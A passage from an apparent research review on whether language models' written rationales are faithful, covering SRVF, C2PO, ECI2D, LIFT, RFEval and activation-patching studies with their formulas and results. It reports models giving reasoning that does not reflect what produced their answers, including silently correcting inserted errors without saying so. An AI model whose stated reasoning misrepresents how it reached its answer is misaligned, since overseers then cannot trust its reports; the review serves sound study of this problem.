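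The supervisor then finds the biased rationales most similar to r and retrieves the sentences they were generated for. These sentences, with their correct labels and unbiased rationales, become the new demonstrations. In the example, the model would see the quotation taken from a report, now labelled Entity-Origin, before answering again. The supervisor checks the new rationale, and the process repeats until one passes, up to five rounds in the experiments. Scores rose over the first three rounds and then levelled off.

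Each new demonstration is a sentence that the model once mistook for the rejected relation, so none of them has that relation as its label. This helps if the first answer was wrong, but if it was right, the new prompt contains no example of the correct relation, like the prompts that SRVF uses to provoke errors. *In-Context Fixation* found that models tend to choose among the labels they have just seen, so wrongly rejecting a correct answer could lead the model to replace it with a wrong one. For the same reason, some successful corrections may come from copying a label rather than from understanding the sentence better.

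### How much the answers improved

Li and colleagues measured performance by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100. "Other" and "no relation" don't count as relations. The table shows Llama-2-7b-chat's average F1 over three datasets and four sizes of labelled set, with three ways of choosing the initial demonstrations.

| Choice of initial demonstrations | Without correction | With SRVF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
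| random | 31.60 | 42.25 | 10.65 |
| similar sentences (SimCSE) | 43.36 | 49.85 | 6.49 |
| retriever trained for the task | 48.41 | 51.65 | 3.24 |

The gain shrinks as the initial retriever improves. Three existing methods were much less effective. Self-Refine, in which a language model looks for errors in its own answer and corrects them, lowered the average by about half a point. Self-Consistency, a majority vote among several answers, raised it by 0.5 to 0.8 points. GRACE, which trains a verifier to pick the best of several answers but does not supply new demonstrations, gained 0.2 to 2.3 points.

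SRVF also helped other models, all of them now old. In tests with the trained retriever and 5 or 10 labelled sentences per relation, the average score rose from 54.47 to 56.94 for Llama-3-70B, the strongest of them, and from 48.69 to 51.60 for GPT-3.5. Llama-2-70b gained the least, 1.23 points.

On two datasets of whole documents, the model must also find the pairs of entities that have a relation. SRVF raised Llama-3-8B's average score on these datasets from 7.90 to 16.09 with random demonstrations and from 18.20 to 20.82 with the strongest retrieval method. The scores remained low, partly because the model had to choose from 96 relations.

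The extra computing time is modest because only rejected answers go through another round. Li and colleagues reported in a reply to reviewers that a 7-billion-parameter model took an average of 0.40 seconds per SemEval sentence, up from 0.31. These figures exclude the time spent collecting the rationales and training the supervisor.

The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it needs labelled data and a trained supervisor. One could use the same data to train a small model to do the whole task. KnowPrompt, which takes this approach, averaged 45.67, better than Llama-2-7b-chat without correction (44.05) but worse than Llama-2-7b-chat with SRVF (47.47).

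### Where the gain comes from

The gain may simply come from SRVF finding better demonstrations. In the reviews that Li and colleagues posted, the chairs of the AAAI conference, which accepted the paper, describe its central idea as a feedback loop for choosing in-context examples and do not mention causal intervention.

The results with random demonstrations partly support this reading. On SemEval, increasing the labelled set from 5 to 50 sentences per relation hardly changed Llama-2-7b-chat's score without correction (48.40 and 49.31), since random selection does not benefit from a larger set. With SRVF, the score rose from 54.89 to 71.27. Much of the gain therefore depends on access to relevant labelled sentences. Averaged over all datasets, SRVF with random initial demonstrations (42.25) scored slightly lower than retrieving similar sentences at the start without correction (43.36).

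In a test on SemEval with 5 sentences per relation, however, Llama-3-70B scored slightly higher with random demonstrations and SRVF (72.01) than with the trained retriever and no correction (71.21). This is only one test on one dataset, but it suggests that SRVF can more than make up for a poor initial choice of demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SRVF one at a time. The next table gives Llama-2-7b-chat's averages over all three ways of choosing the initial demonstrations, with 5 or 10 labelled sentences per relation. The plain in-context learning figure is an average of the published results for the same settings.

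| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| full SRVF | 44.34 |
| supervisor trained with an ordinary classification loss | 43.88 |
| random sampling in place of diversified intervention | 42.39 |
| initial demonstrations reused in every round | 41.89 |
| label copied from the closest retrieved sentence | 40.79 |
| plain in-context learning | 39.0 |
| unbiased rationales collected without label guidance | 36.77 |

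The model gained 2.9 of the 5.3 points when it kept its initial demonstrations but had to answer again after each rejection. In this comparison, rejecting suspicious answers and trying again therefore accounts for a little more than half of the gain, and better retrieval accounts for the rest.

Copying the label of the closest retrieved sentence, without asking the language model to answer again, also beat plain in-context learning. This suggests that the supervisor's vectors contain useful information about the correct relation.

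Contrastive training is the most elaborate part of the method, but it added only about half a point. On Re-TACRED with 10 sentences per relation, the version with an ordinary classification loss scored higher than the contrastive version (43.73 against 42.04).

Label guidance mattered most. Without it, SRVF did worse than no correction, mainly because of its results on Re-TACRED. But the demonstrations also contain label-guided rationales, even in the plain in-context learning runs. Removing label guidance may therefore have weakened the demonstrations as well as the supervisor, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

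### Rationales written with the answer in view

The ablation shows that label-guided rationales are useful. It is much less clear whether they are unbiased, meaning that they show how the model would reach the correct answer from the sentence.

The causal graph has an arrow from the rationale R to the answer Y but none from Y to R, so setting Y would leave R unchanged. Label-guided intervention instead changes the input by putting the correct label in the prompt, where the model reads it before writing the rationale. Ye and colleagues call this situation, in which the answer is settled before the rationale, post-hoc.

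The second step of the procedure does little to rule this out. In a published example, a sentence describes a fuel truck inside a large box, and the label-guided rationale says that the truck serves as the "Content" and the box as the "Container". The model then has to choose from a list that includes Content-Container. It can find the right label by joining the two words, even if it ignores the sentence. The check removes rationales that don't lead to the label, but it cannot show that the remaining ones rest on sound evidence. (Moving a rationale to another problem, a test discussed in the next section, makes such copying harder.)

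To check the rationales' quality, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score them from 1 to 5, and three human experts then adjusted the scores. The averages were 3.9 for Llama-2-7b-chat's rationales and 4.1 for GPT-3.5's. The experts saw GPT-4's scores and reasons first, which may have influenced them. The scoring criteria also cover how well a rationale explains the relation but not whether it is faithful.

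A newer experiment shows that a rationale written when the model is shown the answer can differ in important ways from one written without it, even if both reach the correct answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write rationales for 935 mathematics problems using two kinds of prompt. One contained only the problem, while the other also contained the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only rationales with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of the model on the rationales from each kind of prompt.

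The copy trained on rationales written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, about the same as the original model. The other copy scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the other 44.4%. Filtering for correct answers could not have prevented this gap, because every rationale in both sets had passed that filter.

Most of the loss came from the instruction to reach the answer. When the model could see the answer but was told to derive the solution first, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, it was 1.3 and 0.7 points. SRVF prompts the model to explain why a given relation holds, which is similar to the most harmful instruction.

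SRVF may not suffer a similar loss. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and choosing a relation from a list is more like those tests than like solving an equation. SRVF also uses the rationales as demonstrations and to train the supervisor, not to train the language model.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose three measures of how strongly a rationale depends on an answer that the model could see:

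- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the rationale.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much the visible answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word of the rationale.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the rationale makes it to predict the answer.

For a question Q, an answer A and a rationale R with T tokens, trajectory anchoring is

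A_traj = (1/T) · Σₜ [ H(rₜ | Q, r₍<ₜ₎) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₍<ₜ₎) ]

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. If seeing the answer makes no difference, the two entropies are equal and the measure is zero.

The rationale about the fuel truck would probably score high on lexical anchoring because it contains both halves of the label. SRVF's second step also tends to select rationales with high probabilistic anchoring, since it keeps only those from which the model recovers the label. A high probabilistic anchoring score is not always a flaw, because a sound rationale should also make the answer easier to predict.

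Telling the model not to reveal the label in its rationale may be a poor remedy. Peng and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which lowered lexical anchoring but raised trajectory anchoring. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Models trained on the resulting rationales also performed worse.

Their own method has the model first outline the reasoning as abstract steps, such as "plan" and "infer", and then write the full rationale from the outline. This lowered all three measures. Training the model to write such outlines improved performance by up to 10 points over instructing it to hide the answer. The rationales were for 10,000 chat queries with full responses, so the benefit could be much smaller for a two-sentence rationale about a relation.

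### Errors that may not be biases

The biased collection has a different weakness, because it includes the rationale for every wrong answer the model gave after seeing the misleading demonstrations, whatever caused the error. Li and colleagues call these rationales "potentially" biased.

Suppose the model answers "Product-Producer" for the study sentence after a demonstration with that label. The answer may come from the model's association between data and production, from copying the demonstration's label, or from not having learned what Entity-Origin means. The model may also be right and the dataset wrong, which is a real concern for TACRED, known for its many annotation errors. In that case, the label-guided rationale for the wrong label would go into the unbiased collection.

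Models can also make errors by defaulting to "no relation". Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* that when the list has no suitable option, models often choose "no relation", about twice as often as they invent a relation. SRVF's list does include the correct option, but defaulting to "no relation" would still be an error unrelated to any stereotype about the entities.

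One could test for relation bias more directly by changing only the entities in a sentence. If a model predicts Product-Producer for "data" and "study" but Entity-Origin for two unfamiliar nouns in the same sentence, its associations with the original words probably caused the error. DREB applies this idea to a whole benchmark. Li and colleagues' main experiments keep the original entities, so they show that SRVF reduces errors but not how much less the models rely on the entities.

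Their most direct evidence is a count of which relations the models confuse. Across all the main SemEval experiments, Llama-2-7b-chat misclassified Entity-Destination as Content-Container 687 times, as in the example of the eggs and the box. SRVF reduced this by 250, or 36%. (The total combines 12 experimental settings, so the same sentence can count several times.) We would expect this reduction if SRVF made the model rely more on context, but better examples of the two relations could have the same effect.

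Another problem is that SRVF has the model write all the unbiased rationales with access to the correct label and all the biased ones without it. The supervisor could learn to recognise this difference, for instance if rationales written with the label sound more certain. At test time, the model never has the correct label, so a supervisor that relied on this difference would reject too many good rationales.

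The improved scores show that the supervisor has learned something more useful than that, but they don't show that it ignores the difference. A better control would add correct rationales that the model wrote without the label. Diversified intervention already produces such rationales when the model answers correctly despite the misleading demonstration, but SRVF does not store them.

### C2PO: training the model on both kinds of rationale

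Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, also collect biased and unbiased rationales, but they use them to train the language model itself.

| | SRVF | C2PO |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased rationale | the model explains the correct label | GPT-4o reasons about the question with the correct answer in the prompt |
| Biased rationale | the model's own rationale for an error | the unbiased rationale, rewritten to reach a wrong answer through a named shortcut |
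| Trained model | a small supervisor | the language model |
| Procedure for a new question | check the rationale, change the examples, try again | answer once |

The named shortcut might be "assume doctors are male" or "rely on word overlap". Each training item is a triple (x, r⁺, r⁻) of a question, its unbiased rationale and its biased rationale. The 15,388 triples cover social stereotypes as well as cues such as position, length and shared words.

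C2PO gives each rationale a score based on its average log-probability per token:

S(x, r) = (β/|r|) · Σₜ log π(rₜ | x, r₍<ₜ₎)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a token, |r| is the number of tokens, and β is a constant. The margin ΔS = S(x, r⁺) − S(x, r⁻) is positive if the model finds the unbiased rationale more probable. Training minimises

L = −λ · log σ(ΔS) + (1 − λ) · max(0, δ − ΔS)²

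where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term favours the unbiased rationale, but its effect fades as the margin grows. The second term adds a penalty until the margin reaches δ. Feng and colleagues argue that methods without such a term stop too early, when the model has only a slight preference for the unbiased rationale and can still fall back on the shortcut.

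With their settings, β = 0.1 and δ = 1, this target is very hard to reach, so the penalty will rarely be zero. If the average log-probability is −0.5 for the unbiased rationale and −2.5 for the biased one, the margin is only 0.2. To reach 1, the averages would have to differ by 10, which would make a typical token of the biased rationale about 22,000 times less probable than one of the unbiased rationale.

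Feng and colleagues report very high scores for C2PO on new items from the datasets they used for training. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with C2PO scored 99.6% on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another that shares many of its words. The same model scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing, when trained with DPO, a standard preference-training method. Some other methods did nearly as well as C2PO, including one that scored 99.0%.

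The results are much weaker on two datasets not used in training. On StereoSet, the model scored 60.1%, the same as with the best alternative method. On WinoBias, which asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations, it scored 50.1%, within a point of every other method. C2PO may have taught the model to avoid the shortcuts in its training data without making it less biased in general.

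The scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, also need careful interpretation. Feng and colleagues say they used its ambiguous questions, such as who was uncomfortable using a phone, where the text doesn't give enough information to answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always answering that one cannot tell. The paper also gives the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, as 98.1% in one table and 65.9% in another, without explaining the difference. The two tables agree on the other five tests they share.

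The results for mathematics show little sign of the kind of damage that Lee and colleagues found, even though the model learns from rationales that GPT-4o wrote with the correct answer in view. When Feng and colleagues added C2PO to four other training methods for a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose each time, for example from 71.3% to 76.2%. Its general knowledge score changed little with three of the methods but fell from 51.6% to 46.8% with the fourth.

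C2PO's prompt specifies which shortcut each biased rationale follows, which is a clear advantage over SRVF's biased collection. But these rationales only imitate biased reasoning, and one that openly assumes that doctors are male is unlike most of the biased rationales in the previous section, which didn't mention the cue. Training a model to assign such text a low probability may not stop it from using the same assumption without stating it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that subtle biases that leave no trace in the reasoning may remain difficult to suppress. SRVF's biased rationales are more realistic because they come from the language model's own errors, but nobody knows which of them resulted from a bias.

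## Testing a rationale by editing it or moving it to another problem

SRVF keeps a label-guided rationale if the model can recover the right relation from it, and many systems that collect demonstrations keep any rationale that ends in a right answer. But a wrong rationale can also reach the right answer. Suppose a model has to find the total number of apples in two boxes of two. One rationale adds the number of boxes to the number of apples in each, 2 + 2 = 4, and another multiplies them, 2 × 2 = 4. A filter that checks only the answer keeps both. With three boxes of four apples, adding gives 7, while multiplying gives the correct total, 12.

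The right answer also doesn't show whether the model used the procedure it wrote down. The model may have recalled "4" from a similar problem and written "2 × 2" afterwards. This is another case of observational equivalence, so no number of correct answers can prove that the rationales produced them.

Ye and colleagues propose transfer invariance as a way out. If a rationale contains a real procedure, the procedure should still give correct answers on logically similar problems. For a rationale rᵢ written for problem xᵢ with answer yᵢ, and a similar problem xⱼ with answer yⱼ, they write this as

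P(Y = yᵢ | do(R = rᵢ), X = xᵢ) ≈ P(Y = yⱼ | do(R = rᵢ), X = xⱼ)

Two problems count as similar if their premises, subjects and required type of result have the same structure, even if the numbers and story differ.

### ECI2D: running the rationale as a program

Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a method for choosing demonstrations, called Executable Causal Intervention for Demonstrations Distillation (ECI2D). It works through a set of training problems with known answers:

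1. The model solves a problem and writes, in one response, a rationale and a short Python program that follows the same reasoning. ECI2D discards the response if the answer is wrong.
2. A sentence-similarity model finds 15 related problems, and a language model picks the three that share the original's logical structure.
3. A language model puts the values of each similar problem into the program, with instructions to leave the formula alone.
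4. A Python interpreter runs the adapted programs, and ECI2D compares the results with the known answers.

If the original program consists of a skeleton sᵢ and values vᵢ, the adapted one is ⟨sᵢ, vⱼ⟩. The demonstration stays in the pool if

(1/N) · Σⱼ 1[ Exec(⟨sᵢ, vⱼ⟩) = yⱼ ] ≥ δ

where N is the number of similar problems and δ is a threshold. For mathematics δ is 1, so the program has to be right on all three. On DROP, a reading test whose answers can vary in wording, an F1 score of 0.9 is enough.

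For each new question, ECI2D retrieves the closest demonstrations from the pool and puts them in an ordinary few-shot prompt. Each demonstration includes both the rationale and the program, but the model answers in plain language and runs no code.

The check also rejects some sound rationales. In one published example, a worker earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes, and the program correctly converts minutes to hours. In the similar problem, the worker earns $15 an hour for 3 hours and 20 minutes. The language model inserted 20 minutes instead of 200, so the program returned 5 instead of 50 and the demonstration failed the check. Such mistakes shrink the pool of demonstrations but rarely cause a bad rationale to be accepted.

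Reasoning that depends on general knowledge can't be written in ordinary Python, so a hybrid version lets the program call functions with a name and a description but no code. A language model supplies each function's value and is given only the description and the arguments. One such program selected "hug" as the thing a woman gave a friend to comfort her. The same program selected the correct answer, "embrace", when it was run on a question about what a couple might do besides kissing.

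### Results by model and task

The table compares ECI2D with human-written examples and with a filter that keeps every self-written rationale whose answer is right. Scores are percent accuracy, except for DROP, which uses F1.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, manual | Llama-3-8B, answer filter | Llama-3-8B, ECI2D | Qwen2.5-7B, manual | Qwen2.5-7B, answer filter | Qwen2.5-7B, ECI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
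| GSM8K | 79.0 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| SVAMP | 81.3 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 75.3 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 81.9 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one added clause | 58.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic, two added clauses | 32.0 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| DROP | 76.5 | 75.0 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| Date Understanding | 73.2 | 53.6 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
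| Object Counting | 86.0 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Word Sorting | 54.0 | 50.8 | 59.6 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 24.4 |

The demonstrations for the first five tasks come from GSM8K's training problems, and those for the last four come from DROP's. The tasks that use other datasets therefore test how well the demonstrations work when the questions change. For example, GSM-Symbolic rebuilds school math problems from templates with new names and numbers, and its harder versions add one or two clauses.

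ECI2D beat the answer filter in all 18 comparisons, although the two GSM8K gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues say that the advantage grows as the questions move further from the training problems. This holds for Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 3.3 points on GSM-Symbolic and about 7 on each of the harder versions. Llama-3-8B shows no steady increase, with gains of 0.5, 2.3 and 0.8 points on the same three sets. For two newer models the advantage shrank, from 4.6 points on GSM8K to 1.7 on the hardest set for Qwen3-8B, and from 3.6 to 1.5 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

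Some of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement comes from having programs in the prompt. When the researchers included programs but filtered by answer alone, the model scored 76.8% with one added clause and 62.1% with two. Adding the transfer check raised these scores by 5.2 and 3.2 points. ECI2D beat this control on all nine tasks with both models, which is the best evidence that the check itself is useful.

It is much stricter than the answer filter. For Llama-3-8B, it kept 52% of the mathematics problems and 27% of the DROP problems, while the answer filter kept 86% and 63%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it kept 57% and 32%, while the answer filter kept 93% and 71%. The smaller pool is a handicap. When the researchers randomly cut Llama-3-8B's answer-filtered pool to the same size, the model's GSM8K score fell from 81.9% to 79.2%.

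Making the check stricter by using five similar problems instead of three lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the hardest set from 65.3% to 56.3%, and the model did worse than with the plain answer filter on all five mathematics tasks. Ye and colleagues attribute this to lost variety and to the use of less similar problems, on which small differences in structure make valid programs fail. Llama-3-8B's scores changed much less. The method's advantage evidently depends on choosing the number of similar problems well.

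Human-written examples scored higher than ECI2D's in four of the 18 comparisons. The largest gap was on Date Understanding, where Llama-3-8B scored 62.8% with ECI2D and 73.2% with manual examples. With only an instruction to think step by step and no examples, it scored 70.8%, so the demonstrations ECI2D selected lowered its score. Ye and colleagues note that DROP's questions are mainly about historical events, whereas Date Understanding asks for date calculations. The manual examples came from work on the same tasks used in the test.

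The hybrid version has the same weakness. With demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.6% on that test, 2.3 points more than with the answer filter. On Ruin Names, where the task is to spot the funniest alteration of a film or artist's name, it scored 47.2%, compared with 64.0% with manual examples and 53.6% with no examples.

### What a successful transfer establishes

In step 4 of ECI2D, the Python interpreter, not the language model, computes the answer to the similar problem, so the test cannot measure how the transplanted rationale affects the model. The model that recalled "4" and then wrote "2 × 2" to justify it still passes the test, because its program gives 12 for three boxes of four and the correct answer to every other similar problem. The test shows that the written procedure generalises, but the procedure may have had no part in the original answer.

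A rationale can also fail to transfer and still be faithful. Ye and colleagues call transfer invariance necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is necessary only because they treat a faithful rationale as a procedure that works for every problem of its kind. If the model really did add 2 and 2, its rationale accurately describes a bad method, much like the rationale in the opening section that openly cited "Tuesday". ECI2D would discard both rationales. That is sensible for choosing good demonstrations, but it means transfer invariance tests whether reasoning is valid more than whether it is faithful.

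A shortcut can also pass if it works on all the similar problems. The rule "multiply the two numbers whenever the question mentions boxes" works on any set of problems where every box holds the same number of items. It fails when one box holds three apples and another holds four, but the method would not include that problem because it is designed to use problems with the same structure. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call ECI2D a conservative local filter.

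They also identify an error they call silent repair, in which the model writes a faulty rationale but a correct program. Because the program passes, the faulty rationale enters the pool. An inspection of 500 selected GSM8K demonstrations found no incorrect reasoning, which puts the rate of such reasoning below 0.76% with 95% confidence. In the same checks, three annotators agreed with the choice of similar problems 94.4% of the time on GSM8K and 91.3% on DROP.

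A label-guided rationale can pass SRVF's check by repeating the label. Moving the rationale to another problem exposes this, because a program that only returns "4" fails when the contents of the boxes change.

### Cutting the rationale short or adding a mistake

To find out whether a model's answer depends on its rationale, an experimenter has to change the rationale and let the model finish. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways to do this, which many later studies have adapted. The experimenter can cut the rationale off partway, insert a mistake, reword it, or replace it with dots. In the paper's example, the rationale calculates 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, which is 120, and the inserted mistake is "1x2x3x4x5 = 100". A model that then answers 100 relied on the text, while one that still answers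 120 may have known the answer anyway.

The 2023 models relied heavily on the rationale in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. They relied on it most in AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of reasoning questions. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on it less. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its rationale when it cannot do the task without one. If so, a low reliance score may only mean that the question was easy for that model.

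The version with dots has the simplest formula. If ŷ is the model's answer after its own rationale and ŷ_dots its answer after three dots, the score is

F = 1 if ŷ_dots ≠ ŷ, and 0 otherwise

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies this measure to rationales that a hint-based test has already classed as unfaithful. The two tests can disagree because the hint-based test measures whether the rationale mentions the cue, while this one measures whether the answer depends on the rationale. When "Tuesday" biases the rationale and the rationale then determines the answer, as in the opening section, leaving the cue out of the rationale lowers the articulation rate, but replacing the rationale with dots would change the answer.

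A yes-or-no score misses smaller effects, such as an answer that becomes less probable but remains the model's first choice. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the change in probability instead:

score = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original rationale and r′ is the edited one. A score of 1 means that the edit made the answer about 2.7 times less probable. LIFT is mainly a method for training models. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions of the same models on final answers alone, and the scores of those versions show how much the choice of edit matters:

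| Edit | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, SVAMP | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove a step and everything after it | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.47 | 1.93 |
| replace a step with an irrelevant fact, keep the later steps | 1.10 | 2.05 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| replace a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model write the rest | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

On GSM8K, truncation made Mistral-7B's answer about 50 times less probable, while replacing one step made it only about 3 times less probable. Which kind of replacement had the larger effect also varied by model. On SVAMP, Mistral-7B was more sensitive when the later steps were kept, while Qwen3-8B was more sensitive when it could write new ones. Scores from studies that used different edits therefore shouldn't be compared.

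### Starting the model on a wrong line of reasoning

Reasoning models often write at length, so altering a single step may have little effect. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) makes a larger change. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue.

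They judge the outputs by their stances, meaning the answer that each part of the text supports. Let o be the normal output, with reasoning r and answer a, and let o′ be the output after the insertion, with new reasoning r_new and answer a′. The measure has two ingredients:

- Stance consistency, χ, is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same option, or if the text explicitly says what was wrong when it changes course.
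- Causal influence, κ, is 1 if S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a), where S(·) is the stance of a piece of text.

A model's reasoning counts as faithful on a problem if

RF = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ = 1

Han and colleagues include only cases where the inserted argument opposes the model's normal stance, since otherwise no change would be expected.

In the apple problem, the inserted text might add 3 and 4 to get 7. A model that accepts this and answers 7 is faithful by this measure. One that still answers 12 without mentioning the error is inconsistent, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. But by the formula, a model that points out the error and answers 12 also fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has moved from the original stance. A model can therefore score low because it resists bad reasoning, which most users would want it to do.

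Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the best overall score, 73.3%, and Magistral-Small had the worst, 26.1%. Larger models did not consistently score higher. Qwen3 improved from 42.0% at 8 billion parameters to 73.3% at 32 billion, while gpt-oss fell from 32.1% at 20 billion to 27.5% at 120 billion. Scores averaged 24.2% on code and 28.1% on mathematics, compared with 70.2% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a wrong step in code or mathematics must be corrected for the solution to work, so models fix it without comment. Legal questions allow several defensible arguments, which makes it easier to continue from the inserted one.

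The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion. After adjustment for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which is not statistically significant.

The results on training seem to conflict with the articulation tests, in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged cues more often. In RFEval, adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the score of MiMo-7B from 60.1% to 46.3% and that of Olmo-3-7B from 61.4% to 50.9%. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo-7B's score, from 59.3% to 58.7%. Both findings can be right, because acknowledging a cue in the prompt is a different behaviour from consistently following someone else's argument. The larger declines could also partly reflect better error correction.

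Commercial models are hard to test this way because their providers often block edits to the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the argument in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### Editing checklists, queries and traces

Another drawback of free text in these experiments is that nobody can say exactly what the answer should be after an edit. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false and adding up their weights. If an experimenter changes one entry, the correct new grade can be calculated. The intermediate structures in the other tasks are sub-questions for checking a claim, a database query for checking a statement against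 a table, and a trace of the variables in a short program.

Let m̂ be the structure that the model wrote, ŷ its answer, and C the rule that computes the correct answer from a structure. After the edit, these become m* and ŷ*. Somov and colleagues define

F_ID = (1/N) · Σ 1[ C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ ]

F_Strong = (1/N) · Σ 1[ C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and C(m*ᵢ) = ŷ*ᵢ ]

F_ID is the share of answers that match the model's own structure. F_Strong requires a match both before and after the edit. Across 12 models, the gap between them averaged about 18 to 24 percentage points on three tasks and 7 points on the task with tables.

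This gap reflects more than how models respond to edits. F_Strong will usually be lower even if the edit makes no difference, because passing two tests is harder than passing one. Somov and colleagues also report the share of matches after the edit, which is easier to interpret. Each cell below gives the matches before the edit, after it, and both times.

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Program output |
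|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.70 / 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.47 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.27 / 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.17 / 0.16 |

In chemistry grading, these models followed the edited checklist at least as often as their own. When predicting a program's output, they followed the edited trace much less often, and the largest model followed it least. The grade depends on the checklist, but a capable model can work out a program's output from the code and ignore the trace. As with the models of 2023, more capable models seem to rely less on the written steps when they can work out the answer directly from the input.

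Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than correcting it. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because repairs are only possible on problems where the model got the structure wrong, and those are probably harder.

Stronger instructions to trust the edited structure raised Qwen3-8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 in chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking. Using a tool for the last step worked far better. When the model passed its checklist or query to a program that applied the rule, the gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task.

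Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation. But for program traces, they conclude that the larger models had been bypassing the trace. The tool would close the gap in either case, since the model no longer determines the answer and only has to copy the structure. The result is encouraging for designers of such systems, but it is weaker evidence of what the model relies on when it answers without the tool.

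### Patching the model's internal activity

When an experimenter edits a rationale, the model reads the new text and may change its answer because of it, even if its original answer did not depend on the rationale. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, leave the text unchanged and alter the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a token. Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching.

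Their problems are chains of two to six look-ups among invented words. The prompt lists facts of the form "the r of X is Y", and the model has to state the result of each look-up before it gives the final one. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original facts and keep the run if the answer and its format are correct.
2. Change one fact so that step k gives a different word. Run the model again and save its activations at the place where it states that word.
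3. Return to the original run and insert the saved activations, in one layer, at the place where the model states step k.
4. Let the model continue and record its final answer.

The original prompt already contains the facts that lead on from the substituted word, so the researchers know exactly which final answer should appear. This is a stricter requirement than in earlier patching studies, which mostly measured how much performance fell. A model can fail simply because the patch disturbed it, but it is unlikely to land on one particular wrong word by accident. The measure is the share of steps that pass:

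CLB = (patches after which the answer is the predicted one) / (all patches)

CLB stands for "causally load-bearing". The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the patches in layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answer changes to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| edit the step in the text | 88.2% |
| patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| insert the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |

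About three quarters of the stated steps therefore influenced the answer in the predicted way. As expected, patches made after the model had given its answer never changed it. The effect of patching had disappeared by layer 20, which suggests that later steps read the stated word from earlier layers.

The text edit and the patch gave different results on 125 steps. In 111 of these only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did, a net difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for those with two look-ups compared with 6.6 for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its rationale, and they advise treating its scores as upper limits.

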